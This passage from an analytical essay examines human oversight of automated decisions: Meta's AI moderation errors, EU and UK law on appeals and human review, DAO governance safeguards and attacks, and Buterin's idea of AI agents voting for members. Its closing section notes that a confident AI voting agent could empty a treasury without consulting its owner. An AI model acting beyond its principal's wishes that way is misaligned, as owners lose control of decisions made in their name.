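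The significance of the 13% also depends on which reviewers the software was compared with. Before deployment, Meta compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If the 13% comes from the same procedure, a "mistake" is a disagreement with an expert, and the people who made more mistakes than the software were ordinary reviewers, perhaps working under time pressure. That would be good evidence for replacing a hurried first check, but much weaker evidence for replacing an expert who has read the whole thread and the member's explanation.

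Human decisions also help train the software. According to heise online, Meta's language models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If people decide fewer appeals, Meta will have fewer new decisions to train its models on.

Meta also reports wrongful removals in two ways, as a share of all content and as a share of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts them at less than 0.1% of all the content produced on Facebook and Instagram. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* says that about one removal in ten was wrong on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, and slightly more on Instagram. Both can be true because Meta removes only a small fraction of content. The second figure is more relevant to a member whose post was removed, and it comes to more than 52 million wrongful removals in three months, or about 570,000 a day.

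### When the software suspends a whole group

In June 2025, Facebook wrongly suspended thousands of groups in the United States and elsewhere, the technology news site TechCrunch reported. They included groups for parents, pet owners and people looking for bargains. A bird photography group with almost a million members received a notice about nudity, and a family-friendly Pokémon group with nearly 200,000 members received one about "dangerous organizations". Meta blamed a technical error and said it was fixing the problem.

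Suspending a group is a key decision by almost any test. It cuts off all members, including those who have never broken a rule, from each other and from years of accumulated advice. The administrators cannot overrule it, however carefully they have moderated. Some administrators advised others to wait a few days instead of appealing, in the hope that Meta would reverse the suspensions on its own.

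The incident also shows that central automation can make many mistakes at once, a weakness that error rates don't reveal. A faulty update can close thousands of groups in an afternoon, while a tired reviewer may wrongly close one. The administrators of those groups then all appeal at the same time, when the queue is longest. In a similar case later that year, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful actions for what Meta calls a very brief period. Software that paused whenever suspensions of established groups rose far above their usual level would limit such damage, even before anyone had reviewed a case.

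### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users the most detailed rights to challenge a platform's decisions. Suppose a member of the bicycle-repair group posts a photo of a homemade chain cleaner, and Facebook's software removes it as an advertisement for drugs. If she lives in the EU, she can challenge the removal in up to three stages.

Under Article 17, Facebook must send her a clear and specific statement of reasons that includes the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule it rests on, and the ways she can challenge it. Facebook must also disclose whether software detected the photo and what part automation played in the decision. The duty applies to removals, account suspensions, and decisions to make a post less visible. It does not apply to deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so platforms don't have to explain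 each decision to spammers.

Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to Facebook, free of charge. Article 20(6) requires the company to decide her complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This requirement applies only to complaints, so the first decision may be fully automated.

The Act does not define "supervision". On the most natural reading, a qualified person must contribute something to each decision. A company might argue that an employee need only watch over software that handles thousands of complaints and step in when one looks odd. Even the first reading leaves open how long the person must spend and what she must see, so a token click might be enough unless a regulator or court looks more closely.

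In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's Facebook and Instagram broke the DSA because users could not explain their appeals or attach supporting evidence. The member with the chain cleaner could say that she disagreed, but not that the bottle contained degreaser, so a reviewer might have no more information than the software had.

If Facebook rejects her complaint, Article 21 lets her take it to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. She pays nothing or a nominal fee, and Facebook has to engage in good faith. The decision does not bind Facebook, but she can still go to court. The body can decide whether Facebook applied its drug policy correctly, but it cannot give the group a say in what the policy should be.

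The DSA protects individuals better than it protects communities. Its rights belong to users, meaning people or legal entities, and most online groups are neither. When Facebook suspends a group of 5,000 members, an administrator in the EU can complain about the effect on her, but the members have no collective right to a hearing. The Act also defines content moderation as something providers do, so it covers Reddit's own filters but probably not a rule that a volunteer writes for AutoModerator. Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints and out-of-court dispute settlement, although they must still give reasons for their decisions.

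### When does a person's involvement count?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

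Losing a post about chain cleaner would hardly count as a significant effect, but losing an account on which someone's business depends might. Companies can try to avoid meeting the other condition, "solely", by adding a token reviewer, and courts have begun to examine what such reviewers did.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts, and a bank used one of these scores to decide on a loan. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision. The court held that producing the score was already an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the decision, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA could say that the bank had decided.

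The same reasoning could apply to a platform that scores members for harassment and leaves the banning to someone else. If moderators almost always follow the score, producing it might count as the decision, and whoever runs the scoring software would have to justify it. Even if a moderator clicked "confirm" on a ban, a court would need to ask how much that click depended on the score.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of several drivers who had lost their Uber accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees on its risk team had made the decisions, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. In a parallel case, the court ruled that Ola, another ride-hailing company, had to explain how it scored drivers for the likelihood of fraud. Under these rulings, a platform that wants to rely on human review must be able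 to show what its reviewers did, and a record of forty confirmations in ten minutes would not help its case.

The case closest to online communities is *Mekić v X*. In October 2023 X, formerly Twitter, made the account of the Dutch researcher Danny Mekić harder to find. Its software had wrongly linked his post about a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material to the abuse itself. X did not tell him, and he learned of the restriction from other people. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had failed to give him the reasons the DSA requires. In a separate ruling, it found that the restriction fell under Article 22, because software had imposed it and it significantly affected Mekić, who used the account for his work. A penalty can therefore be significant even when the member keeps his account and all his posts stay up.

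The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, and ministers can make more detailed rules. The provisions came into force in February 2026. They also loosened the restrictions on automated decisions, so British companies may now make most significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

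EU law may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision instead. Platforms would then find it easier to justify automatic bans, but members would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

The EU's AI Act has the most demanding rules on human oversight, but they mostly do not apply to moderation. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and it explicitly mentions automation bias. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the Act's list of these covers fields such as hiring, credit, education and policing, but not ordinary moderation of posts and members. The Commission has proposed delaying the high-risk rules, but its proposal would not extend them to moderation.

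| Rule | What it covers | What a person has to do | Main gap for communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Removals, suspensions and reduced visibility | Nothing, but the platform must disclose automation | A reason can be given and still be wrong |
| DSA, Article 20 | Complaints to the platform | Qualified staff supervise the decision | The Act does not define supervision |
| DSA, Article 21 | Disputes that the complaint did not settle | An outside body examines the case | The result does not bind the platform |
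| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Intervene if the affected person asks, under the main exceptions | Most removed posts are too minor |
| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Intervene if the affected person asks | Most automatic decisions are allowed |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems | Oversee the system and be able to stop it | Moderation is mostly not high-risk |

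### How often do appeals succeed?

Platforms send their statements of reasons to a public EU database and label each decision as fully, partially or not automated. These labels should make it possible to track the spread of automation, but platforms choose them and can label a decision partially automated when somebody clicked "confirm" after four seconds. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined 353 million records from the database's first 100 days and found that many were inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies in X's records. The share of decisions reported as automated is therefore a poor guide to how many cases a person really considered.

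In early 2026 the European Commission reported that EU users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and that the platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Appealing is therefore worthwhile for many users, and many of the original decisions were mistakes by the platforms' own standards.

A 30% reversal rate doesn't mean that 30% of all removals were wrong, because people who think they have a good case are more likely to appeal. A low rate doesn't prove that a platform is accurate either, because reviewers who miss errors make the platform look better. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and that 60 of the wronged authors appeal, along with 90 whose posts did break the rules. Reviewers who make no mistakes would reverse 40% of the appealed decisions, while reviewers who notice only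 half of the errors would reverse 20%.

Outside dispute bodies handle far fewer cases. The Commission counted just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and the bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. In most of these disputes, the platform had already reviewed its decision and upheld it, so the platforms' own reviews evidently missed many errors. But few users persist this far, and they are not typical, so the 52% rate may not hold for other decisions.

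A successful appeal also does not always show that the platform's software was wrong about the post. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Ireland, decided more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so cases against the platforms. That total includes default decisions, which it makes when a platform does not supply the disputed content.

### Could people review every appeal?

Platforms argue that they receive too many appeals for people to review them all. Meta told the UK Parliament that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, or 12 million a day, and that its software had found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. Reviewing each account for thirty seconds would take about 12,500 eight-hour shifts a day. If platforms guaranteed human review, the operators of fake accounts could also overwhelm the reviewers by using software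 to appeal against every ban.

Even so, a very small error rate wrongly excludes many people. If one in a thousand of those accounts belonged to a real person, Meta would have shut out 1.1 million people in three months.

Reviewing removed posts is more manageable. Going by figures from Particle.news, Facebook and Instagram made at least 490 million removals in the third quarter of 2025, or about 5.3 million a day. If users appealed 5% of them and each appeal took three minutes to review, the work would fill about 1,660 shifts a day. The 5% is only an assumption, and difficult cases would take longer. But Meta, which according to Platformer was planning to spend up to $135 billion in 2026 as it built AI infrastructure, could afford a few thousand reviewers. For ordinary posts, human review therefore seems possible, though more expensive than platforms would like. The stronger objection is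 that the reviewers would need to know hundreds of languages and local contexts.

Platforms can also argue against human review on grounds other than cost. If AI makes fewer mistakes than people, sending appeals to people could lead to more wrong decisions, and it would expose more reviewers to disturbing material. The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, accept in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI could spare reviewers some of the worst content and reduce wrongful removals. They want Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and to have its systems audited regularly.

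But a system that is more accurate on average may still be the wrong one to use to review appeals against its own decisions. The Oversight Board argues that an appeal is ineffective if it repeats the same automated process with the same inputs. Suppose software wrongly bans 1,000 people. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors, and whose own mistakes are unrelated to the software's, would leave 200 people banned. The same software using the same evidence would leave nearly all 1,000 banned, however rarely it makes mistakes overall. A different model that also takes the member's explanation as input should do better, though it may make some of the same errors if both models learned from the same past decisions.

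Making appeals take more effort can reduce the number that people have to read. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AppealMod* with the volunteer moderators of a subreddit that had more than 29 million members. The moderators wanted to decide every ban appeal themselves, but they were spending a lot of time on insincere or abusive ones. A bot, also called AppealMod, asked banned members for more information about their case and sent the moderators only the appeals of those who supplied it.

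In a four-month randomized experiment, moderators saw only 30% of the initial appeals in the AppealMod group, and less than 10% of those with toxic wording. They granted about as many appeals as in the comparison group, where they saw every appeal. This suggests that the questions did not drive away many people with good cases, although the total may have stayed the same because some gave up while the extra information helped others succeed. People who write English poorly seem the most likely to give up.

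If the same share of appeals reached Meta's reviewers, the 1,660 shifts would fall to about 500. Meta's users might respond differently from a subreddit's members, and professional spammers could have a language model fill in the form. The DSA offers some protection by requiring platforms to suspend, after a warning, the handling of complaints from people who often submit plainly unfounded ones.

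Campaigners and the Oversight Board differ on how much human review to demand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, helped to write the Santa Clara Principles of 2018, which called for appeals to go to a person who had no part in the first decision. In 2020 it wanted automated moderation to be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal against. By July 2026 it had dropped the demand that automation be temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, EFF's York and McSherry (2026) recalled the 2020 demands but conceded in the title that automation would remain. The sequel, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, focuses more on holding companies accountable for systems they will not give up.

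The Oversight Board asks for less human review than the Santa Clara Principles do. In its June 2026 decision, the Board said users should be able to explain their appeals in writing and perhaps tag them with an exception that might apply, such as satire or news reporting. It also said platforms should tell users what part automation played and let them see the reasons for a ban even after they lose access to the account. It wanted people to review "edge cases" first, especially when a single violation leads to a permanent ban. The Board offered these as guiding principles for the industry, since the case was a pilot and included no formal recommendations to Meta.

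The Board also wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable and under which rules, broken down by region and language. Its list leaves out how many appeals a person read and how many succeeded, which would show most directly whether human review is working. The Board may go further in its next report. In October it asked the public, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), how LLM moderation systems should pass cases to people and handle appeals. Meta has given the Board early, confidential access to its new enforcement system.

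If people review only edge cases, a platform needs a way to find those cases. If its software refers only low-confidence decisions, reviewers will never see its high-confidence mistakes, and the ban of the pigeon rescuers may have been one of these. A platform could instead select cases by their consequences, and require a person to decide whether to permanently close an established account or an active group. There are far fewer such closures than removed posts or newly created fake accounts.

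But waiting for a person can be dangerous. The account in the Board's case had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta reviewed them only after she complained to Meta employees she knew. The Board agreed with the permanent ban but criticized the delay and the lack of lesser penalties. The only restriction Instagram imposed before a permanent ban was to stop an account from broadcasting live. Software that hid such posts and froze the account for a few days would protect the journalist at once and give a person time to decide whether the ban should be permanent.

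## How can members stop a decision that code will carry out by itself?

Facebook can restore a member's account at any time, even after she loses an appeal. But nobody can reverse most payments from a DAO's treasury, so members have to stop a bad decision before the contract executes it, using safeguards that the DAO built in beforehand. Each safeguard works only if somebody notices the problem in time and has the power to act.

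### From draft to execution

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain more cheaply than Ethereum can. Holders of its token, ARB, govern it through a DAO. Proposals that affect its core software take about 49 days, according to the timetable in Aave Labs' *Approve Release of Frozen ETH* (2026).

| Stage | Time | What members can do |
|---|---|---|
| Forum discussion | 1 week | Object, or persuade the author to change or drop the proposal |
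| Trial vote | 1 week | Show that the proposal lacks support |
| Notice before the binding vote | 3 days | Read the code, alert others, lend votes to an active delegate |
| Binding vote | 14 to 16 days | Vote against, or withhold votes needed for the quorum |
| Waiting period on Arbitrum | 8 days | Start moving money off the network, or ask the security council to step in |
| Sending the result to Ethereum | At least 1 week | The same |
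| Waiting period on Ethereum | 3 days | Finish moving money |
| Execution | Immediate | Nothing, unless a later vote can undo the effect |

The binding vote normally lasts 14 days, but it runs for 16 if the proposal reaches its quorum only in the last two days, so a large holder cannot win with a last-minute surprise. Trial votes usually take place off the blockchain, on a website called Snapshot. *Slaying the Dragon* notes that such votes are cheap but that a DAO may fail to honour them. A vote on the blockchain costs more and triggers the code directly.

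Members read a proposal's text, but the contract executes its code, and the two can differ. In the forum thread Arbitrum DAO's *[Constitutional] AIP*, a voter noticed that a transfer of about 30,766 ether (Ethereum's currency) was 0.05 ether short in the code. The difference, roughly a hundred dollars, probably covered the transaction fee. It was harmless, but members had to compare the numbers to know that.

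Other DAOs move much faster. In 2024, a proposal at Compound, a lending service, could go from submission to execution in about a week, with two days' notice, three days of voting and a two-day timelock.

### What each brake costs

A quorum can be too low to stop one large holder or too high for the DAO to decide anything. Arbitrum adjusts its quorum to half the available delegated votes, but never below 150 million ARB or above 450 million, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). If a DAO counts all votes towards the quorum, opponents can help a proposal pass by voting against it. With a quorum of 400,000, for example, a proposal with 300,000 votes in favour would fail if nobody else voted, but pass if 150,000 votes were cast against it. Compound avoids this by counting only votes in favour.

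A timelock gives people time to react, but it delays good decisions as much as bad ones, including repairs to faulty code. Publishing a repair during the delay can show attackers where the fault is.

A guardian is a person or small group that can cancel an approved proposal before execution. Guardians usually can't pass anything themselves, which limits the damage they can do. But they can block a proposal that most members want, including one to remove them.

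A security council has wider powers. ARB holders elect the twelve members of Arbitrum's council, and any nine of them can together change the core software immediately. In May 2026 they used this power to repair a flaw in one of the timelock contracts. The Arbitrum Foundation's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), shows that the repair came less than three days after the Foundation alerted the council. An ordinary proposal would have taken seven weeks. The drawback is that members have to trust nine people not to use this power for other purposes.

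Under optimistic approval, a proposal's opponents have to act, rather than its supporters. *Social Choice Around Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Talmon, 2023) describes a version by Aragon, which makes software for DAOs, in which proposals pass unless a member challenges them. Lido, a service described below, uses a similar procedure for routine payments, which go ahead after 72 hours unless holders of 0.5% of its voting tokens object. This saves members from voting on every invoice, but it also treats their silence as consent, so a payment can pass without a single vote if nobody is watching.

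As a last resort, members can leave with their share of the money. MolochDAO, a grant-making group founded in 2019, allows this during a waiting period after each vote, except for members who voted for a proposal that is still pending. A majority can then spend only the money of people who chose to stay. But an exit right can also attract people who never cared about the group. In September 2023, holders of more than half the tokens of Nouns DAO, an art collective, left with about $27 million. Many had paid less for their tokens than they took out of the treasury. Exit works badly when members share something they can't divide, such as a reputation or an archive.

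### Lido's veto for people without votes

Lido combines a timelock, a veto and an exit right. Its customers deposit ether, which Lido uses to help secure Ethereum in return for rewards, and receive a token called stETH that represents their deposit. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on Lido's rules, so they could pass a decision that harms depositors who had no vote. Depositors could leave, but Ethereum releases these deposits through a single queue, and a mass withdrawal could take weeks or months. According to Lido's *Dual Governance*, the system of that name, which started on 4 July 2025, gives depositors time to withdraw before such a decision takes effect.

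An approved proposal normally waits three days. Depositors who object can lock their stETH in a special contract. If they lock 1% of all stETH, the delay grows to at least five days, and it rises with the amount locked to a maximum of 45 days at 10%. If the increase is linear, locking 5.5% gives a delay of about 25 days. The LDO holders can use this time to cancel the proposal, after which the depositors take their tokens back.

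If the locked share reaches 10% and the LDO holders don't back down, a "rage quit" begins. Nothing the DAO has approved can take effect until every objector's stETH has been turned back into ether. Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* warns that the objectors' ether then stays locked for another 60 to 180 days, though the LDO holders can't touch it.

Reaching the thresholds takes a lot of money. If there were nine million stETH and ether cost $1,600, objectors would need to lock up $144 million to lengthen the delay and $1.44 billion to force a rage quit. A small depositor can object only as part of a large group. According to Lido's *LIP-28*, the proposal that set these numbers, two teams tested them with game theory and simulations. The system held up as long as depositors acted in time, which is the most important assumption.

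Lido also planned for failures in dual governance, its system for protecting thousands of depositors from LDO holders, by giving emergency powers to a few named people. Under *LIP-28*, four members of a seven-person committee could block execution during a proposed first year, and five could switch dual governance off. A separate set of committees can break a deadlock by executing a blocked proposal.

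### What a longer delay changes

Suppose a DAO has 10 million votes, a quorum of 400,000 and a usual turnout of 600,000. A newcomer buys 650,000 votes and proposes to pay $20 million into a fund that she controls. She has only 6.5% of all votes, but she can meet the quorum alone and outvote the usual voters 650,000 to 600,000 even if they all oppose her. To outvote her, they need another 50,001 votes, or about one in 175 of the 8.75 million that normally stay idle.

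Members who oppose a proposal need enough votes before the ballot closes, and often before it opens. Many voting contracts count the votes each account held at the start, so that nobody can buy tokens, vote and sell them the same afternoon. Where members must also delegate their tokens before they can vote, a holder who hears of the proposal on the second day of voting may be too late. Extra notice before a vote therefore helps opponents more than the same number of days after it.

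If members don't react until the newcomer has won, their remaining options depend on the timelock. The table assumes that a new proposal needs five days for notice and voting.

| What opponents might try after the vote | Two-day timelock | Ten-day timelock |
|---|---|---|
| Vote again on the same proposal | No | No |
| Organize and bargain with the newcomer | Barely | Yes |
| Ask a guardian to cancel, if there is one | Yes, if the guardian answers quickly | Yes |
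| Pass a cancellation that takes effect at once | No, it takes 5 days | Yes, if they can outvote her |
| Pass a cancellation that must wait out the same timelock | No, it takes 7 days | No, it takes 15 days |
| Withdraw their own money, if that takes a week | No | Yes |

Lengthening the timelock doesn't help if a cancellation has to wait just as long, because the cancellation will always arrive five days late. A DAO that wants its members to be able to change their minds needs a faster route for stopping a proposal than for passing one. Even then, the newcomer can vote her 650,000 tokens against the cancellation. The delay gives members more time to respond, but they still have to read the proposal and have enough votes to cancel it.

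### How few votes can decide

A holder with 6.5% would be powerless if most members voted, but turnout was only 4.3% in the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues measured, so that holder could outvote all the usual voters combined. Even decisions about the brakes attract few voters. On *LIP-28*, which could freeze every decision the DAO makes, 108 voters cast 50.92 million LDO, about 5% of the one billion in existence. Low turnout weakens brakes such as quorums and optimistic approval, because both depend on members who usually don't take part.

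Public vote counts can also hide how concentrated power is. One person can use several accounts, and Tan and colleagues warn of "Dark DAOs", secret cartels that would buy votes without revealing who was behind them. Other members might mistake one buyer for fifty small voters.

Some DAOs also hold voting power in other DAOs. The best-known case is Convex, which collects voting tokens from users of the exchange Curve and has at times held about half of Curve's voting power. People who vote in Convex therefore influence what Curve does. Suppose one DAO holds half the votes in another and casts them as a block. If holders of 10% of the first DAO's tokens vote on how to cast that block, holders of just over 5% of its tokens can direct half the votes in the second DAO. Members of the second DAO see one very large voter, and they cannot join its internal vote or easily find out who won it.

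Talmon attributes low participation partly to members' limited attention and suggests, among other remedies, letting randomly chosen members decide, like a jury. A jury of fifty might read a proposal that 5,000 members would ignore. But choosing accounts at random would favour whoever had opened the most accounts, so the DAO would first have to establish which accounts belong to different people.

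### The DAO and the Ethereum fork of 2016

The DAO, an early investment fund, raised more than $150 million from 11,000 backers, according to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*. Investors who disliked its decisions could split off into a "child DAO" and take their share with them. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used this exit right to take other people's shares.

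Buterin (2016) explained the same day, in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, that the attacker had called the contract's "split" function, then called it again from inside the first call. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares this to a cash machine that lets someone withdraw repeatedly before it updates the balance. About 3.6 million ether, worth between $50 million and $60 million, went into a child DAO, according to BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"*.

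The DAO had votes, a quorum and curators who checked who could receive investments, but none of these applied to a split, and nobody could pause the contract. The most useful safeguard was the rules for new child DAOs, which kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, though nobody had designed them for that purpose. Volunteers used the time to drain much of the remaining money themselves and keep it safe. Fortune's *Ethereum fall out* (2016) describes this as, in essence, stealing the money back.

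Recovering the rest meant changing Ethereum's records, a step called a hard fork. On 15 July, Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that no single entity could make this decision, including the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the software's development and for which he was writing. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported that 87% of the vote in an informal poll, weighted by ether holdings, was in favour. The voters held only about 5% of all ether.

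On 20 July, a day before the deadline, the new software moved about 12 million ether, including what the volunteers had rescued, to a contract that paid it back to investors. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that roughly 85% of miners, who ran the computers that extended the ledger, adopted the new version. Others kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. The developers had lobbied for the fork, but the people who ran the network's computers decided whether it happened. The DAO's investors had a say only to the extent that they also held ether or ran such computers.

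### Two votes that followed the rules

Beanstalk, a project that issued a cryptocurrency meant to stay at one dollar, had a fast track for emergencies. Members with two-thirds of the voting power could execute a proposal once it had been public for 24 hours. On 16 April 2022 someone submitted two proposals, one to donate to Ukraine and one to hand over the project's funds.

The next day, the attacker took out about $1 billion in flash loans, which need no collateral because the whole transaction fails unless the borrower repays the loan within it. In a single transaction, the attacker exchanged the borrowed money for more than two-thirds of the voting power, approved and executed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans. The project lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $76 million.

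The 24-hour wait worked as written but failed to stop the proposal because it came before the vote. Members had a day to read the proposal but no reason to think it could pass, and when one anonymous borrower's votes appeared and decided the outcome, they had no time to act. Counting only the votes that people held a day earlier would have made the loans useless, and a timelock after the vote would at least have given members a chance to respond. The developers shut the project down afterward. When it restarted in August 2022, members voted off the blockchain, and a small group of key holders had to carry out the results.

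Compound's dispute two years later looked much like the worked example. A group called the Golden Boys, associated with a large investor known as Humpy, proposed moving 499,000 COMP (Compound's voting token), worth about $24 million, into a fund it ran. Two attempts failed before the third, Proposal 289, passed on 28 July 2024 by 682,191 votes to 633,636. The votes in favor represented less than 7% of the 10 million tokens, but the quorum was only 400,000.

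Opponents noticed the plan and turned out in large numbers, but still lost by 48,555 votes. The two-day timelock then gave both sides time to bargain. By 30 July, Humpy had agreed to cancel the proposal, and Compound's contributors had agreed to propose paying part of the service's income to COMP holders. The delay helped only because the winner was willing to negotiate. One investor and a few contributors settled a question on which 1.3 million votes had just been cast. Compound later added a guardian who can cancel proposals.

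### Arbitrum freezes stolen money

In April 2026, attackers stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service that issues a token backed by deposits of ether. They held 30,766 ether from the theft, worth about $70 million, on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's security council froze that ether on 21 April (Arbitrum Foundation, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2026).

The council had no built-in way to freeze the funds, so it changed the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, adding a function that could send a transaction as if it came from someone else's account. It used this function to move the ether out of the attacker's account to an address that nobody controls, then restored the original contract, all in a single operation. In the forum, many members thanked the council. Several also pointed out that it had shown it could act in the name of any account, and asked it to publish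 rules for when it would do so again.

Releasing the ether required a DAO vote. In a trial vote that ended on 7 May, 182.18 million ARB were cast for giving it to a fund for the victims and about 1,740 against, with 18.1 million abstaining. But the vote didn't settle the matter. On 30 April, a lawyer for families who had won American court judgments against North Korea had posted a legal notice in the DAO's forum. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, claimed that North Korea had an interest in the frozen ether and warned that moving it could be contempt of court.

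The court then allowed a transfer to Aave LLC, a company involved in the recovery, which agreed that the notice would still apply to the ether. It also ruled that voting on this transfer would not break the notice, as the Arbitrum Foundation's *[Constitutional] AIP* told members when the binding vote opened. Delegates disagreed about how free that vote was. The governance team of L2BEAT, a research group, wrote that the court had not compelled the DAO to do anything. Another delegate supported the plan because the notice made it "the most viable path forward". The emergency freeze had worked within days, but nine council members decided on it, and a judge decided which transfer members could safely approve.

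The council used the same method again at the end of October, freezing 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB after thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that, by 2 December, holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour of returning the money, just above the quorum of 150 million. That is 1.6% of the roughly 10 billion ARB in existence. If holders had cast 11 million fewer, the proposal would still have been short of a quorum. When releasing money requires a vote, low turnout can make a temporary freeze permanent.

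### Should code be final?

Some people hold that code protects people only if it binds everyone. If a group can reverse a theft, it can also reverse a payment that is merely unpopular, so everyone's money depends on staying in favour. On this view, people who invest in a badly written contract should bear the loss, because rescuing them weakens the guarantee for everyone else. Todd objected in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* (2016) that the attack had hit one program running on Ethereum, not Ethereum itself, and complained of heavy pressure to support the fork.

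The Arbitrum case gives this side another argument. The American claimants could address their notice to the DAO because the DAO could move the ether. Once a group can suspend code, courts and governments can tell the group how to use that power, and criminals can threaten the people who hold the keys.

Others reply that code contains mistakes that nobody chose. The DAO's investors had agreed to let members leave with their own share, but not with everyone else's. A contract that keeps paying a thief follows its program without responding to any of the reasons members had for adopting it, so it fails the tracking condition, and someone has to be able to interrupt it.

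Code has also never been quite as final as its defenders suggest. Ethereum had no security council in 2016, but its developers and miners forked the network to recover the funds taken from The DAO. Most victims can't count on a fork, because it needs the cooperation of a whole network. Without a formal emergency power, getting help depends on whether the people who run the network consider the victims important enough. Ethereum did not fork to rescue Beanstalk, whose losses in dollars were about three times as large as The DAO's.

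Suspension is easiest to justify when almost everyone can recognize a theft, as with Kelp DAO. Compound was a harder case because critics called Proposal 289 an attack, while supporters said it would earn a return on idle tokens. The winners held real tokens and got more votes, so a council that cancelled the proposal would have protected the treasury by overruling an election. Beanstalk falls in between, since its attacker met every written condition with votes borrowed for a few seconds. A DAO can settle some of these cases in advance, for instance by stating that borrowed votes don't count, but it cannot foresee all of them and has to rely on somebody's judgment for the rest.

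Emergency powers keep human control over decisions but give it to a few people. This satisfies the tracing condition fairly well, since council members understand the system, sign their decisions and can be asked to explain them. The system still tracks other members' reasons only if the council shares those reasons. Elections are a limited safeguard, because the large token holders who can pass a proposal can also help elect the people who might veto it.

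A DAO can keep such powers narrow. A guardian who can only cancel decisions is less dangerous than a council that can rewrite any contract, and a council that has to publish its reasons is easier to vote out. A DAO can also set some powers to expire, as Lido planned for its emergency committee. Automatic expiry works better for the power itself than for each action taken under it, because if Arbitrum's freeze had lapsed after a month without a vote, the thieves would have regained the ether.

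## Can AI agents vote for members without taking over the decision?

Quorums, vetoes and cancellation votes fail when members don't take part. An AI agent could take part for a member by reading every proposal and voting as that member would. But the votes might reflect the model's tendencies more than the members' wishes, and turnout figures would not show whether this had happened.

### Buterin's proposal

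In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed that each member have a personal language model that votes for them. It would infer its owner's preferences from their writing, conversations and stated values, and ask the owner about important votes when it was unsure. Buterin did not want AI to govern by itself. He had called that a bad idea in 2025 and suggested human jurors instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"*.

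Buterin mainly argues that people have too little attention for all the decisions a DAO requires. If members have to decide something every week, they take part eagerly for a month and then lose interest, he wrote in a January post quoted in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*. The usual remedy is for members to lend their votes to a delegate. Buterin objects that they then have little further influence and that power becomes concentrated among a few people, as Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* reports.

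His proposal adapts liquid democracy, in which members can vote themselves or lend their vote to a delegate, often a different one for each topic, and take it back at any time. A popular human delegate can accumulate thousands of votes, whereas a personal agent would hold only its owner's. However, if thousands of members used agents built on the same model, the company that trained it could have more influence than any human delegate, and the public vote count would not show that influence.

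The rule for when the agent asks its owner is the most important part of the design. Under Buterin's rule, the agent asks only when it is unsure and the matter is important, so a confident but mistaken agent could vote to empty the treasury without asking. Under Traders Union's looser version, the agent asks when a decision is either high-impact or ambiguous. That would produce more questions, but it is safer for key decisions because the owner would make all of them.

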